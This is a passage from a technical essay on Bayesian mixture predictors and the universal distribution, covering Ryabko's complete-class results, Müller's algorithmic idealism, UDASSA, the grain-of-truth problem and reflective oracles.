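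However, the mixture can also miss patterns that take much less computing to predict than it uses. With $L=20$ and a million steps per program, it runs about two trillion steps for each forecast, nearly all of them on programs that predict nothing useful. A rival predictor that runs a single well-chosen program for ten million steps uses 200,000 times less computing. That program exceeds the mixture's time limit, so the mixture's guarantee does not cover it, and the mixture's regret relative to the rival can grow without limit.

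## Arguments that every good predictor is a mixture

Another defense of mixtures starts from requirements that any reasonable forecaster should meet. The aim is to show that any forecaster who meets them already uses a mixture or could switch to one with little loss. If the argument worked for mixtures over programs, it would support them without assuming that the world is computable.

### Coherent forecasters

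In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a forecaster avoids bets that are certain to lose her money exactly when the prices she considers fair obey the rules of probability. Suppose she considers 60 cents fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next bit is 1, and 50 cents fair for one that pays a dollar if it is 0. Someone can sell her both for $1.10, and she then loses 10 cents whatever the bit is. The philosopher David Lewis later extended the argument to learning. If she plans to update her probabilities in any way other than by conditioning on the data, someone who knows her plan can offer her a series of bets that she will accept and that are certain to lose her money overall.

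In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar conclusion from axioms about preferences. One axiom requires that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if maximising expected benefit under a single probability distribution.

These arguments support having a measure and conditioning it on the data, but they don't determine the measure. A forecaster who starts from the uniform measure is coherent, though she never learns anything. A forecaster who has seen a million 1s and is nearly certain that a 0 comes next is also coherent.

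Coherence also makes every forecaster a Bayesian in a trivial sense, because any measure is a mixture whose only component is itself. The claim that good predictors are mixtures therefore has content only after someone has specified the hypotheses. De Finetti proved that in one case the hypotheses follow from the forecaster's own judgment. If she considers the order of the bits irrelevant, so that any two strings of the same length with the same number of ones are equally probable (110, 101 and 011, for example), then her measure must be a weighted average over coins with different biases, with weights that she chooses.

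The universal distribution does not quite meet de Finetti's standard, because it is only a semimeasure. The toy machine described earlier prints 1 as its first bit with probability 5/8 and 0 with probability 1/8. If these probabilities set the prices of one-dollar tickets, an opponent can buy a ticket on each bit for a total of 75 cents and collect a dollar when the bit arrives. Normalising the forecasts removes the problem, as does treating the end of the output as a third possible outcome.

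### Rules that no other rule beats

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald derived a link to Bayesian methods from a weaker requirement, admissibility. One rule *beats* another if its expected loss is no higher under any hypothesis and lower under at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule beats it.

As before, coins A and B land 1 with probability 2/3 and 1/3. An observer sees three tosses of one coin and has to say which it is.

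| Rule | Chance of error if the coin is A | Chance of error if the coin is B | Prior weights on A that make the rule optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always name A | 0 | 1 | 8/9 or more |
| Name A after at least one 1 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 2/3 to 8/9 |
| Name A after at least two 1s | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1/3 to 2/3 |
| Name A after three 1s | 0.70 | 0.04 | 1/9 to 1/3 |
| Name A if the first toss is 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | None |

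The rule that looks only at the first toss is inadmissible, because going by the majority of the tosses has a lower chance of error under both hypotheses. Each of the other rules is optimal for some prior.

We can see why this happens by plotting each rule as a point whose coordinates are its two error probabilities. An observer can also choose between two rules at random, which gives any point on the line segment between them, so the achievable points form a convex region. An admissible rule lies on the lower left edge of this region, where a straight line can touch the region without crossing it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two errors, and these weights are the prior for which the rule is optimal.

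For forecasts under log loss, the optimal rule is the mixture itself. Let $\xi=wA+(1-w)B$, and let $\rho$ be any other predictor. Then

$$w\,D_n(A\,\|\,\rho)+(1-w)\,D_n(B\,\|\,\rho)\;=\;w\,D_n(A\,\|\,\xi)+(1-w)\,D_n(B\,\|\,\xi)+D_n(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The last term is positive unless $\rho$ and $\xi$ agree on the first $n$ bits, so no other predictor has as low a weighted loss as $\xi$. Every admissible predictor is therefore a mixture of A and B.

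However, admissibility depends on which hypotheses are chosen. Over a million tosses of either coin, a forecaster who always says 1/2 loses on average about 81,700 bits more than one who uses the true probabilities, while the equal mixture of A and B loses at most 1 bit more. But if the coin is fair, the mixture falls far behind, as the earlier example showed. Wald's argument also gives no reason to prefer one prior to another, since any prior that gives both coins positive weight produces an admissible predictor.

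### When the source belongs to the class

With infinitely many hypotheses, Wald's conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Ryabko points out in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) that the usual conditions are hard to verify when predicting infinite sequences, and he proves a result for log loss that requires no conditions on the set of hypotheses. His *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* (2019) adds a bound for finite data.

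Let $\mathcal C$ be any set of measures, possibly uncountable and without any structure, and let $\rho$ be any predictor. Then there is a mixture $\nu$ of countably many members of $\mathcal C$ such that, for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal C$ and every $n$,

$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,\nu)\;\le\;D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)+8\log_2 n+O(\log\log n)$$

Over a million bits, the term $8\log_2 n$ is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per step. If the source belongs to $\mathcal C$, a forecaster who considers only mixtures over $\mathcal C$ therefore loses very little in the long run.

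Countably many components are enough even when each one is deterministic. One of Ryabko's examples is the set of all individual sequences in which the frequency of 1s tends to 1/3. Each member of the set assigns probability 1 to a single sequence. The coin that lands 1 with probability 1/3 loses about 0.918 bits per step on these sequences, and no predictor has a lower average loss on all of them. The theorem implies that a countable mixture of members of the set does as well as the coin.

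A simplified version of his construction shows how. For each length $n$ and each possible number of 1s, it lists all the opening stretches of that length with that many 1s, and continues each one to an infinite sequence in the set. It gives length $n$ a total weight of $1/(n(n+1))$, divides that equally among the $n+1$ possible numbers of 1s, and divides each share equally among the stretches. If the first 10,000 bits contain 3,333 1s, the mixture has lost at most about 9,216 bits, compared with 9,183 for the coin. The chosen sequences include one that matches the data so far. It will probably fail soon, but other sequences in the mixture match the data for longer.

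The general proof also balances a process's advantage over $\rho$ against the loss from giving that process a small weight. For a fixed length $n$, a process in $\mathcal C$ has an advantage of $r$ bits on the data to which it gives $2^r$ times the probability that $\rho$ gives. We choose processes one at a time, each time taking the one whose data at this level add the most $\rho$-probability to what the earlier choices already cover. The added portions do not overlap and never increase, so the $l$th has a $\rho$-probability of at most $1/l$. About $2^r$ choices, times a power of $n$, therefore cover all but a negligible part of the data that any process in $\mathcal C$ would produce at this level. Each chosen process can then have a weight of about $2^{-r}$, divided by a power of $n$. The factor $2^{-r}$ loses $r$ bits, which cancels the advantage, and the powers of $n$ account for the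 logarithmic term.

*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko 2017), the conference version of the 2016 paper, describes the asymptotic result as a complete-class theorem for prediction. For every predictor, some mixture over $\mathcal C$ has a long-run average loss at least as low on every member of $\mathcal C$. Wald's claim about admissible rules would often apply to nothing under this standard, because no predictor would be admissible. In the example with frequency 1/3, we can average the coin equally with any one of the sequences. The new predictor loses at most 1 bit in total on that sequence, instead of 0.918 bits per step, and at most 1 bit more than the coin on every other. We can improve any predictor for this set in the same way, so none is admissible. Ryabko shows that the same happens whenever no predictor can bring the average loss to zero on the whole of $\mathcal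 C$.

No constant bounds the mixture's excess over $\rho$ in every case. For example, let $\mathcal C$ be the set of sequences with only finitely many 1s, and let $\rho$ be the fair coin, which loses $n$ bits on the first $n$. In any mixture over $\mathcal C$, the total weight $r_n$ of the sequences whose last 1 comes at position $n$ or later tends to zero. The $2^{n-1}$ possible $n$-bit openings that end in a 1 share this weight, so on at least one of them the mixture loses at least $n-1+\log_2(1/r_n)$ bits. Its excess over the coin's loss therefore grows without limit, but the growth may be extremely slow, which leaves a wide gap between this lower bound and $8\log_2 n$. The gap matters for simple classes. On coins with an unknown bias, Laplace's rule has an expected excess of only about 10 bits after a million tosses, so allowing another $8\log_2 n$, or about 160 bits, is a large addition.

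The theorem guarantees that some weights work, but others may fail badly. Ryabko gives an example in which hypothesis $k$ prints $k$ 0s and then 1s forever, while the actual data are all 0s. With weights proportional to $1/k^2$, the mixture loses about 14 bits on the first 10,000 symbols. With weights $2^{-k}$, it loses 9,999 bits, because almost all the weight is on hypotheses that switch to 1s early. The universal weights work well here, since the number $k$ has a program of not much more than $\log_2 k$ bits. Nobody has a general method of finding suitable weights for an arbitrary set of hypotheses.

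### When some member predicts the source well

A forecaster may doubt that the source belongs to $\mathcal C$ but still believe that some member of $\mathcal C$ predicts it well, meaning that the expected extra log loss per step tends to zero. When $\mathcal C$ is the set of computable measures, the coin with an uncomputable bias is a source outside $\mathcal C$ that some member predicts well.

Ryabko proves that, in this case too, if a single predictor succeeds on every source that at least one member of $\mathcal C$ predicts well, then so does a mixture of countably many members of $\mathcal C$. This result holds only in the limit and gives no bound for finite data.

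For some sets, no such predictor exists. Ryabko shows this for the stationary processes, even though one mixture can learn every source that is itself stationary. For any infinite sequence of bits, however irregular, we can define a process by a pointer that moves along the sequence and prints the bit at each position it visits. From position $j$ the pointer moves to $j+1$ with probability $j^2/(j+1)^2$ and otherwise returns to the start. The process is stationary if the pointer's initial position is drawn from its long-run distribution, which puts it at the first position about 61 per cent of the time. The pointer then visits the first $n$ positions in order with probability about $0.61/n^2$, so the process, used as a predictor, loses at most about 41 bits on the first million bits of the sequence.

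Some stationary process therefore predicts each sequence well, even if the sequence is nothing like that process's typical output. A forecaster who succeeded whenever some stationary process did would have to predict every sequence well, and Ryabko's worst-case sequence shows that this is impossible.

The situation is simpler for forecasts of the whole infinite future. If one predictor merges with every process in $\mathcal C$, then so does some countable mixture of members of $\mathcal C$, whatever positive weights those members are given. The mixture also merges with every source that some member of $\mathcal C$ merges with. So when predictors are judged by merging, it does not matter whether the members of $\mathcal C$ are possible sources or only rival predictors.

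### Experts that no mixture can combine

If the source can be anything, the forecaster can treat the members of $\mathcal C$ as experts and try to keep the average regret relative to each of them close to zero. This is impossible with too many experts. Suppose that for every infinite sequence of bits, there is an expert that gives the sequence's next bit a probability of 2/3 as long as the data have matched the sequence, and 1/2 after that. Then, whatever the data, some expert loses only 0.585 bits per step, but every forecaster loses at least 1 bit per step on some sequence.

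In *Things Bayes can’t do*, Ryabko (2016) constructs a set of experts for which one predictor has an average regret that tends to zero relative to all of them, whatever the data, but no mixture of the experts has this property.

His example uses three symbols, 0, 1 and 2. It has one expert for each typical sequence of a coin that lands 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, where a sequence is typical if the frequency of 1s approaches $p$ at a suitable rate. As long as the data match an expert's sequence, the expert gives 1 a probability of $p$ and 0 a probability of $1-p$. After the first mismatch, it gives 2 a probability of 1 at every later step.

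Let $p=0.11$. The coin then loses an average of 0.5 bits per symbol on its own output. If the data are one of the typical sequences, the expert assigned to that sequence also loses about 0.5 bits per symbol, because that expert makes the same forecasts as the coin.

A good predictor is easy to find. Ryabko averages the coin with two other predictors, a uniform guess among the three symbols and a mixture of all sequences that end in endless 2s. On a typical sequence, this average loses at most $\log_2 3$ (about 1.6) bits more in total than the coin. If the sequence ends in endless 2s, its total loss is finite. On any other sequence, every expert eventually gives probability zero to a symbol that occurs, so every expert's loss becomes infinite and the average does no worse.

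Now consider a mixture of the experts with any prior $W$, and let the data be a typical sequence $x$. An expert whose sequence departed from the data at an earlier step has predicted a 2 that did not come, and is out of the running. All the others have given the data the same probability as the coin, $\beta_p(x_{1:n})$. The mixture's probability is therefore

$$\xi(x_{1:n})=\beta_p(x_{1:n})\,W(x_{<n})$$

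where $W(x_{<n})$ is the prior weight of the experts whose sequences agree with $x$ before its $n$th symbol. The first factor costs about 0.5 bits per symbol. The second costs at least as much on average, because there are about $2^{0.5n}$ typical opening stretches and they have to share a total prior weight of 1.

| Predictor, on typical sequences with $p=0.11$ | Average loss per symbol | Loss over 10,000 symbols |
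|---|---|---|
| The expert assigned to the actual sequence | 0.5 bits | About 5,000 bits |
| Ryabko's predictor | 0.5 bits | At most 1.6 bits more |
| A mixture of the experts with the best prior | 1 bit | About 10,000 bits |
| A fair coin between 0 and 1 | 1 bit | 10,000 bits |

The extra loss arises because the mixture gives probability to the symbol 2, which never appears. The best prior draws the experts' sequences from the coin itself. When a 1 appears, 89 per cent of the remaining weight is on experts whose sequences had a 0 there. These experts forecast a 1 with the same probability as everyone else, so they have not yet lost any weight, but they now predict a 2. The mixture therefore gives 2 a probability of 0.89 after every 1 and 0.11 after every 0. This adds 3.18 bits to the loss after each 1 and 0.17 bits after each 0, which averages 0.5 bits per symbol.

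The mixture can lose more than a uniform guess among the three symbols. With $p=1/3$, the value in Ryabko's informal account, the mixture loses at least 1.84 bits per symbol on average, while the uniform guess loses 1.58.

In the theorem for sources that belong to $\mathcal C$, a process made up for its tiny weight by giving the data far more probability than the rival predictor did. Here even the right expert gives the data no more probability than the coin does, so nothing compensates for its small weight. Ryabko argues informally that other ways of combining the experts would fail for the same reason, including the weighting methods of prediction with expert advice and the minimum description length principle, which chooses the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data. He proves the result for Bayesian mixtures under log loss.

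The example requires uncountably many experts, because the constant limit on a mixture's regret holds for any countable set. There are only countably many programs, so the counterexample does not affect mixtures over them. The universal distribution, adapted to three symbols, even predicts about as well as each of Ryabko's experts. Its components include the coin with $p=0.11$ and every sequence that ends in endless 2s, because all of these are computable.

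Mixtures also work for many uncountable sets. Ryabko proves that a mixture can achieve vanishing average regret relative to all processes with finite memory, whatever the data. Such a process has finitely many parameters, and rounding them to nearby fractions hardly changes the average loss on any sequence, so countably many processes can approximate the rest. In the counterexample, no expert can approximate another, because any two eventually make incompatible forecasts.

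### Choosing a class that contains the source

Ryabko uses these results to advise statisticians whose model captures only some features of a source. He recommends enlarging the model until it contains the source, even if no predictor can then bring the average loss to zero, rather than treating the model's members as experts and aiming for a small regret. He warns that if the model is not enlarged, every combination of its members may be useless.

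In the earlier example of arbitrary bits and their copies, the enlarged model would contain every process that follows the copying pattern, however it generates the bits at the odd places. No forecaster can then guarantee an average loss below half a bit per step. Ryabko suggests treating the unknown part of a source as fair coin tosses, which achieves an average loss of half a bit here.

This is good advice when the statistician can say which features are known and let everything else vary. But she can rarely be sure that the enlarged model contains the source. The set of all measures certainly contains it, but the theorem is trivial for that set because any predictor is already a member. The more she enlarges the model, the more her forecasts depend on the prior, which the theorem doesn't help her choose.

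The advice is less compelling for someone who averages over programs. Ryabko remarks that predicting all computable measures is not the ultimate goal unless one accepts that all probabilities in the world are computable. A forecaster who doesn't accept this would have to add uncomputable measures to the class to follow his advice. A suitable countable mixture over the larger class would exist, but perhaps no program could approximate it. The danger he warns of does not require enlarging the class, because it arises only for uncountable classes and the class of computable measures is countable. A forecaster who doubts that the world is computable can keep the mixture over programs and rely on its regret bound.

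## Weights read as chance, indifference or concern

The arguments from coherence and admissibility leave the prior weights almost entirely open. Proponents of the universal distribution have offered reasons for its weights that do not require believing that our world is simple. The weights might follow from indifference between the possible inputs to a machine, be the real chances of what an observer will see next, or measure how much a person cares about each possible world.

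### Indifference between inputs

Someone who knows nothing about the input to a machine might treat all inputs of the same length as equally likely. The toy machine described earlier prints endless 1s if its input begins with 0, copies the rest of the input if it begins with 10, and prints nothing if it begins with 11. Of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, 513 produce eight 1s: the 512 that begin with 0, and one that has eight 1s to copy. Only one input produces the irregular string 10110010. Eight 1s are therefore 513 times as likely as 10110010, although the only assumption was about inputs.

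On any machine, a given program of $\ell$ bits begins a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of all inputs of any given longer length, which is the same weight that coin tosses give it. So all inputs of a given length can have equal weights, even though infinitely many programs cannot.

But one could just as well be indifferent between outputs. Each string of eight bits would then have probability 1/256, and applying the same rule at every length gives the uniform measure, under which earlier bits never change the prediction for the next one. Indifference has long had the problem that its results depend on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. Someone who knows only that a square's side is less than 2 metres might think the side equally likely to be above or below 1 metre, or might think the area equally likely to be above or below 2 square metres, and these judgments conflict.

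One answer is that inputs are like causes, and that we should be indifferent between causes rather than effects. But indifference between outputs is the same as indifference between the inputs to a machine that only copies. The preference for patterns comes from choosing a universal machine instead, and someone with no reason to think that a computation produces the data has no obvious reason to choose one. A universal machine can imitate the copying machine, so its user never predicts much worse than the copying machine's user, but this defence repeats the regret argument.

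In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) gives a more interesting reason to start from inputs. He imagines drawing a string at random from an urn that contains all finite strings. With a real urn, how the hand moves determines which balls are easy to draw. In mathematics, the only way to draw a string is to describe it, so strings with short descriptions are the easiest to draw. Müller then replaces the mathematician who writes descriptions with a universal machine that reads random programs, because a machine can carry out every step of a formal derivation.

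He offers this only as motivation, and the last step narrows descriptions to programs. A mathematician can define "the first million binary digits of the halting probability" in one line, but no program much shorter than a million bits prints those digits. Weighting strings by their programs rather than their definitions therefore already favours what machines can compute.

Equal treatment of inputs also turns out to be unnecessary. Sterkenburg's result that other random inputs yield the same class of universal distributions is easy to illustrate with a coin that lands 1 nine times out of ten. Build a machine $V$ that reads its input in pairs, turns 10 into a 1 and 01 into a 0, ignores 00 and 11, and passes the resulting bits to a universal machine $U$. The pairs 10 and 01 both have probability 0.09, so $U$ receives fair coin tosses, and $V$'s output has exactly the distribution $M$. Now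 feed the biased coin directly to $U$, and let $M'$ be the distribution of the output. Since $U$ can imitate $V$ after reading some codeword $c$,

$$M'(x)\;\ge\;\beta(c)\,M(x)$$

where $\beta(c)$ is the probability that the biased coin spells out $c$. If $c$ consists of 25 ones and 25 zeros, $\beta(c)$ is about $2^{-87}$, so $M'$ never loses more than about 87 bits more than $M$. A program can also turn fair tosses into biased ones, which gives a similar limit in the other direction.

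One can therefore assume that an input of ten 1s is billions of times as likely as an input of ten 0s and still get a universal distribution. Indifference could at most settle the constant factors, but changing the machine alters those too, so indifference adds little to the case for the universal weights. The argument still assumes computability, because one must choose to be indifferent between the inputs to a universal machine rather than between some other possibilities.

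### A law for what an observer sees next

Müller, a physicist, treats the weights as a law of nature. A finite string of bits represents an observer's state, which is everything in her memory and current observations, conscious or not. At each step the string gains one bit, and Solomonoff's normalized version of $M$ gives the chance of each possible bit. These chances are not beliefs, since an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall even if it is too simple to believe anything. The theory does not assume an external world, so it cannot assume that the world is computable.

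Müller (2026) is motivated by unusual situations in which physics does not seem to tell people what to expect. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, he describes a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their body and simulate them on a computer. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later, and that there is nothing left to be uncertain about. Müller thinks the question deserves an answer, and proposes that the method of induction that works in ordinary science also gives the chances in cases like this.

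The toy machine shows how a lawlike world can emerge from such a postulate. Suppose an observer's chances are the machine's normalized forecasts. Her first bit is 1 with probability 5/6. As before, each further 1 makes the next one more likely, while a single 0 leaves only the copying rule. With probability 2/3 she never sees a 0, and with probability 1/3 she ends up with fair coin tosses. In either case her experience comes to follow a simple law, although neither law determined her chances at the start.

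Müller proves that, in the full theory, single regularities tend to persist. The result applies to any property that a program can check at every step and that some next bit can always preserve, such as a share of at least 90 per cent 1s in any string of ten bits or more. Some program prints a sequence that always has this property, so $M$ gives every opening stretch of that sequence a probability of at least some positive constant $c$. The chance that the property holds $n$ times in a row is therefore at least $c$ for every $n$. So the chances of a violation at each next step, given an unbroken record so far, add up to at most $\ln(1/c)$ over the whole future, which is about 69 for $c=2^{-100}$. Contrived properties, such as the last bit being 1 up to step $N$ and 0 afterwards, also persist, but they usually need longer programs, so this bound is higher.

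To get a whole law rather than a single regularity, he runs Solomonoff's theorem in reverse. For any computable measure $\mu$, there is a set $S$ of sequences that has $\mu$-probability 1 and on which $M$'s forecasts converge to those of $\mu$. By dominance, the observer's own chance $P$ of getting a sequence in $S$ satisfies

$$P(S)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(S)\;=\;2^{-K(\mu)}$$

So every computable law has some chance of becoming the one her experience follows, and the guaranteed chance is larger for simpler laws. It is about one in a thousand for a 10-bit law and about one in $10^{30}$ for a 100-bit law.

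Müller does not know whether an observer's chances settle on some computable law with probability 1. Adding up the inequality over all computable measures shows that the probability is at least their total weight in $M$, which is less than 1 because $M$ also gives weight to semimeasures that lose probability. If the mixture contained only computable measures, the observer would be certain to end up seeming to live under one of them, because drawing a sequence from a mixture is equivalent to choosing a component according to its weight and then drawing the sequence from that component.

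Once her chances are close to those of a simple $\mu$, a short program that turns random bits into her observations predicts what she will see. The program's computation contains much besides her string, and she can treat the rest as an external world that causes her experiences. The computation began in a simple state, which Müller compares to the Big Bang. Her observations can still be complex, like a series of coin tosses, because only the law needs a short program.

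The computation may also contain the growing record of another observer, Bob. The chances that the computation gives him then converge to those the postulate gives him directly, again by Solomonoff's theorem, so the two observers seem to share a world. But convergence takes time, and if Bob's record is much simpler than the laws of the world together with his place in it, what the first observer sees happen to Bob may be a poor guide to what Bob will probably experience. Müller calls Bob in this case a "probabilistic zombie".

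*Algorithmic Idealism* discusses what would count against the theory. The theory might imply large fluctuations in the laws of nature, which we do not observe, or that observers typically see a world without the peculiar correlations of quantum physics. Müller has shown that such correlations can arise, but only under unproved assumptions about how observers forget. Forgetting is the main gap in the theory, since an observer's string only grows. The postulate also implies that an observer's experience never ends, because another state always follows the present one. In the current version she also keeps all her memories, but Müller suspects this is only an artefact of leaving out forgetting. Evidence that some physical process has uncomputable probabilities would be another problem, because the proof that the postulate agrees with ordinary physics relies on the physical Church-Turing thesis.

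These tests are weaker than they look, because Müller counts as a prediction only what holds for every universal machine, and he accepts that a suitable machine can give the next bit almost any probability. So after any finite history, the theory gives no definite chance that the laws will continue to hold, and no machine-independent limit on how complicated they should be. A defender could always attribute an observed irregularity to the early period before the chances settle.

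The theory drops the assumption that an external world is computable, but it still produces a computable world because it starts from a mixture over programs. Müller chooses that mixture partly because Solomonoff induction should succeed wherever physics does, and here he appeals to the physical Church-Turing thesis as an empirical finding. Anyone who doubts that thesis has less reason to adopt the postulate.

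### Weights for an observer's position

Suppose that a huge universe contains $10^{90}$ brains that formed by chance and match yours exactly, false memories included. Most of them are about to experience chaos. Judging by the number of brains, you should expect chaos too. Müller replies that your chances of experiencing chaos depend only on your present state, not on how many copies of it exist, and that it makes no sense to ask which copy you are.

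Another proposal, UDASSA, is to accept the question and answer it with program lengths. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption", which is a rule for reasoning as if one were a random draw from all moments of experience. Wei Dai originated UDASSA on his mailing list in the late 1990s but has since rejected it.

The proposal starts from the difficulty that simulating a world is not enough to predict what *you* will see, since Bob may see red and Sally blue in the same world. The program also has to find one observer in the simulation and print that observer's data. If it uses $w$ bits for the world and $l$ bits for the observer's position, its weight is $2^{-(w+l)}$. If it takes 40 bits to locate Bob and 43 to locate Sally, and you don't know which of them you are, you should think you are eight times as likely to be Bob as Sally.

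Weighting by program length has two advantages over counting observers. Infinitely many observers can't all have the same positive probability, but weights based on program length always have a finite total. Large worlds also don't get more weight just because of their size. Suppose a world has $2^{40}$ places, about a trillion, each with a 40-bit address, and 1,000 of them contain someone with exactly your experiences. Those positions have a total weight of $1{,}000\times2^{-40}$. A world twice as large, with 2,000 such people, needs 41 bits per address, so the total stays the same. A rule that favours worlds in proportion to the number of people in your situation would make the larger world twice as likely.

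But some addresses are much easier to describe than others. A 40-bit address of all 0s might take only 10 bits to specify. If identical people were in a trillion identical rooms, one at each address, everyone should give a probability of roughly one in a thousand to being in the room with the simple address. A bet on that room that pays 2,000 times the stake would look attractive to all of them, and all but one would lose. It is hard to understand why the simplicity of an address should matter so much when nobody in the rooms can see it.

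These calculations also assume that the shortest program for someone's experiences has one part for the world and a separate part for the position. Nobody has shown this, and a shorter program might use some bits for both, for example by treating the code for the laws of physics as an address. Even if the parts are separate, nobody knows how long the shortest descriptions of positions are, and their lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. Some advocates expect a simulated mind to be more likely to find itself on a computer with thicker wires, since larger objects may be easier to locate, but this is little more than a guess. It is also unclear why you should be an observer at all, since a single particle may be easier to locate.

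UDASSA is right that a prediction of someone's experiences must specify both their world and their position in it, but this doesn't make its conclusions about particular cases trustworthy. It also still relies on computability, because both the world and the method of finding an observer in it have to be programs. A world that no program can simulate therefore gets no weight of its own.

### Concern for possible worlds

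Dai has also suggested that the weights might not measure likelihood. He lists several ways to interpret probabilities, including the view that all possible worlds are real and that the probability of a world is how much one cares about it.

Reading the weights as chance or as concern leads to the same decisions, because decisions depend only on weights multiplied by benefits. Suppose someone can choose between 1 unit of benefit in a world with a 10-bit program and 500 units in a world with a 20-bit program. With weights of $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-20}$, the products are about 0.00098 and 0.00048, so she chooses the single unit. She may do this because she thinks the world with the longer program is 1,024 times less likely to exist. Or she may believe that both worlds exist and care 1,024 times less about the one with the longer program.

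Her learning also looks the same as a forecaster's conditioning on data. After seeing a 1, she sets aside the worlds in which someone in her position sees a 0, because her current choice makes no difference there. The remaining worlds keep their relative weights.

If an agent's weights express how much she cares about each possible world, no fact about the world can show that they are wrong. She needs no evidence that the world is simple, and her choice of universal machine becomes a matter of taste. But this makes it impossible to criticise weights that seem plainly unreasonable. Imagine a gambler who cares almost only about worlds in which an ordinary coin will land 1 on each of the next thousand tosses, and who bets everything she owns on this. When a 0 appears, she has lost her money only in a world she hardly cared about. Most people would say she was wrong about the coin rather than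 that she has unusual values.

It is also hard to justify caring half as much about someone's suffering because the program for their world is one bit longer. If concern covers infinitely many worlds and its total is finite, it must diminish somewhere, but countless other weightings would also keep the total finite.

On this interpretation, nobody has to believe that our world is computable. Someone with the universal weights just doesn't care about worlds that no program can produce. The guardian in Dai's story, which stopped people from buying the aliens' halting oracles, would not need to be certain that the oracles were fake. It would not care about the customers in any world where the oracles worked. Treating the weights as concern doesn't require this limit, and anyone who finds it callous can care about uncomputable worlds too, but their weights will no longer be those of the universal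 distribution.

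## Changing the hypotheses instead of defending the assumption

Other researchers change the hypotheses themselves, rather than only interpreting the weights as chance, indifference or concern. The need for this change is clearest when the data depend on the predictor, because realizability can then fail even if the laws of nature are computable and simple.

### Two players who predict each other

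In the game of *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player scores a point if the choices match, and the second scores a point if they differ. They play forever, and each wants to predict the other's choices.

Suppose both players use Laplace's rule, which suits an opponent who tosses a coin of unknown bias. The first player chooses the side that the other has shown more often, the second chooses the side that the other has shown less often, and both choose heads in a tie. The first player then plays 3 heads, 7 tails, 11 heads, 15 tails and so on, with each run four longer than the last. A short program predicts all of these choices, but the second player's forecasts settle near 1/2. Each player considers only the hypothesis that the other is tossing a coin, but acting on the resulting forecasts makes both of them play deterministically.

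A larger class of hypotheses does not solve the problem. A player who predicts with $M$ and acts on the forecasts follows an uncomputable strategy, since no program can work out which side has the higher probability under $M$ after every possible history. If both players do this, each faces an opponent whose strategy is uncomputable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, but two players cannot each be more powerful than the other.

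In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that play in an infinitely repeated game approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player plays a best response to their own beliefs and those beliefs give some positive probability to the strategies the others actually use (a *grain of truth*). In an approximate Nash equilibrium, nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

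Small classes are easy to find. One comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting in any one round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The class contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. For any prior over these strategies, some strategy in the class is a best response. But Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is enough to break this property.

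John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the difficulty is general. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out his result, no class of strategies for games like matching pennies can meet all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The class still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping heads and tails.
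- For every randomised strategy, the class has a deterministic one whose moves the randomised strategy always gives at least some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

If the second player's strategy is deterministic and the first player learns to predict it, the first player wins almost every round, so the second player's strategy is far from a best response. Good play therefore has to be random, but a Bayesian player has no reason to randomise unless it expects exactly the same payoff from heads and tails.

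### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes. To avoid this, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) to give all programs access to the same oracle, which answers questions of the form "Does program $T$, given input $x$, print 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The program $T$ may itself use the oracle.

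The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random. If $T$ sometimes prints nothing, the oracle may assign the missing probability to either bit, as long as it does so consistently.

Letting the oracle randomise prevents a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong, because the program prints 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where any answer is allowed. With a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would answer yes 70 per cent of the time.

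A fixed-point theorem extends this to all programs at once. A table listing the probability of a yes to every possible question determines how every program behaves, and the programs' behaviour determines which answers are correct. The theorem guarantees that for some table, the correct answers are the ones already in it. For the contrary program above, the correct answer is yes if the probability $q$ of a yes is below 1/2, and no if $q$ is above 1/2. A graph of the correct answer against $q$ drops from 1 (yes) to 0 (no) at $q=1/2$. Allowing random answers fills in the vertical drop, so the graph crosses the diagonal, where the correct answer equals $q$.

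Leike and colleagues then take all programs that can use such an oracle, and use the oracle to assign any missing probability so that every program defines a measure. A program with access to the oracle can forecast with a mixture over this class, so the class contains its own mixture.

Putnam's construction of a bad sequence no longer leads to a contradiction. Let program $C$ query the oracle on whether the mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Suppose $C$ has weight 0.1 and the other components together assign probability 0.9 to a 1. The mixture then assigns a 1 probability at least 0.81, whatever $C$ prints. The oracle returns yes, $C$ prints 0, and $C$'s weight rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53.

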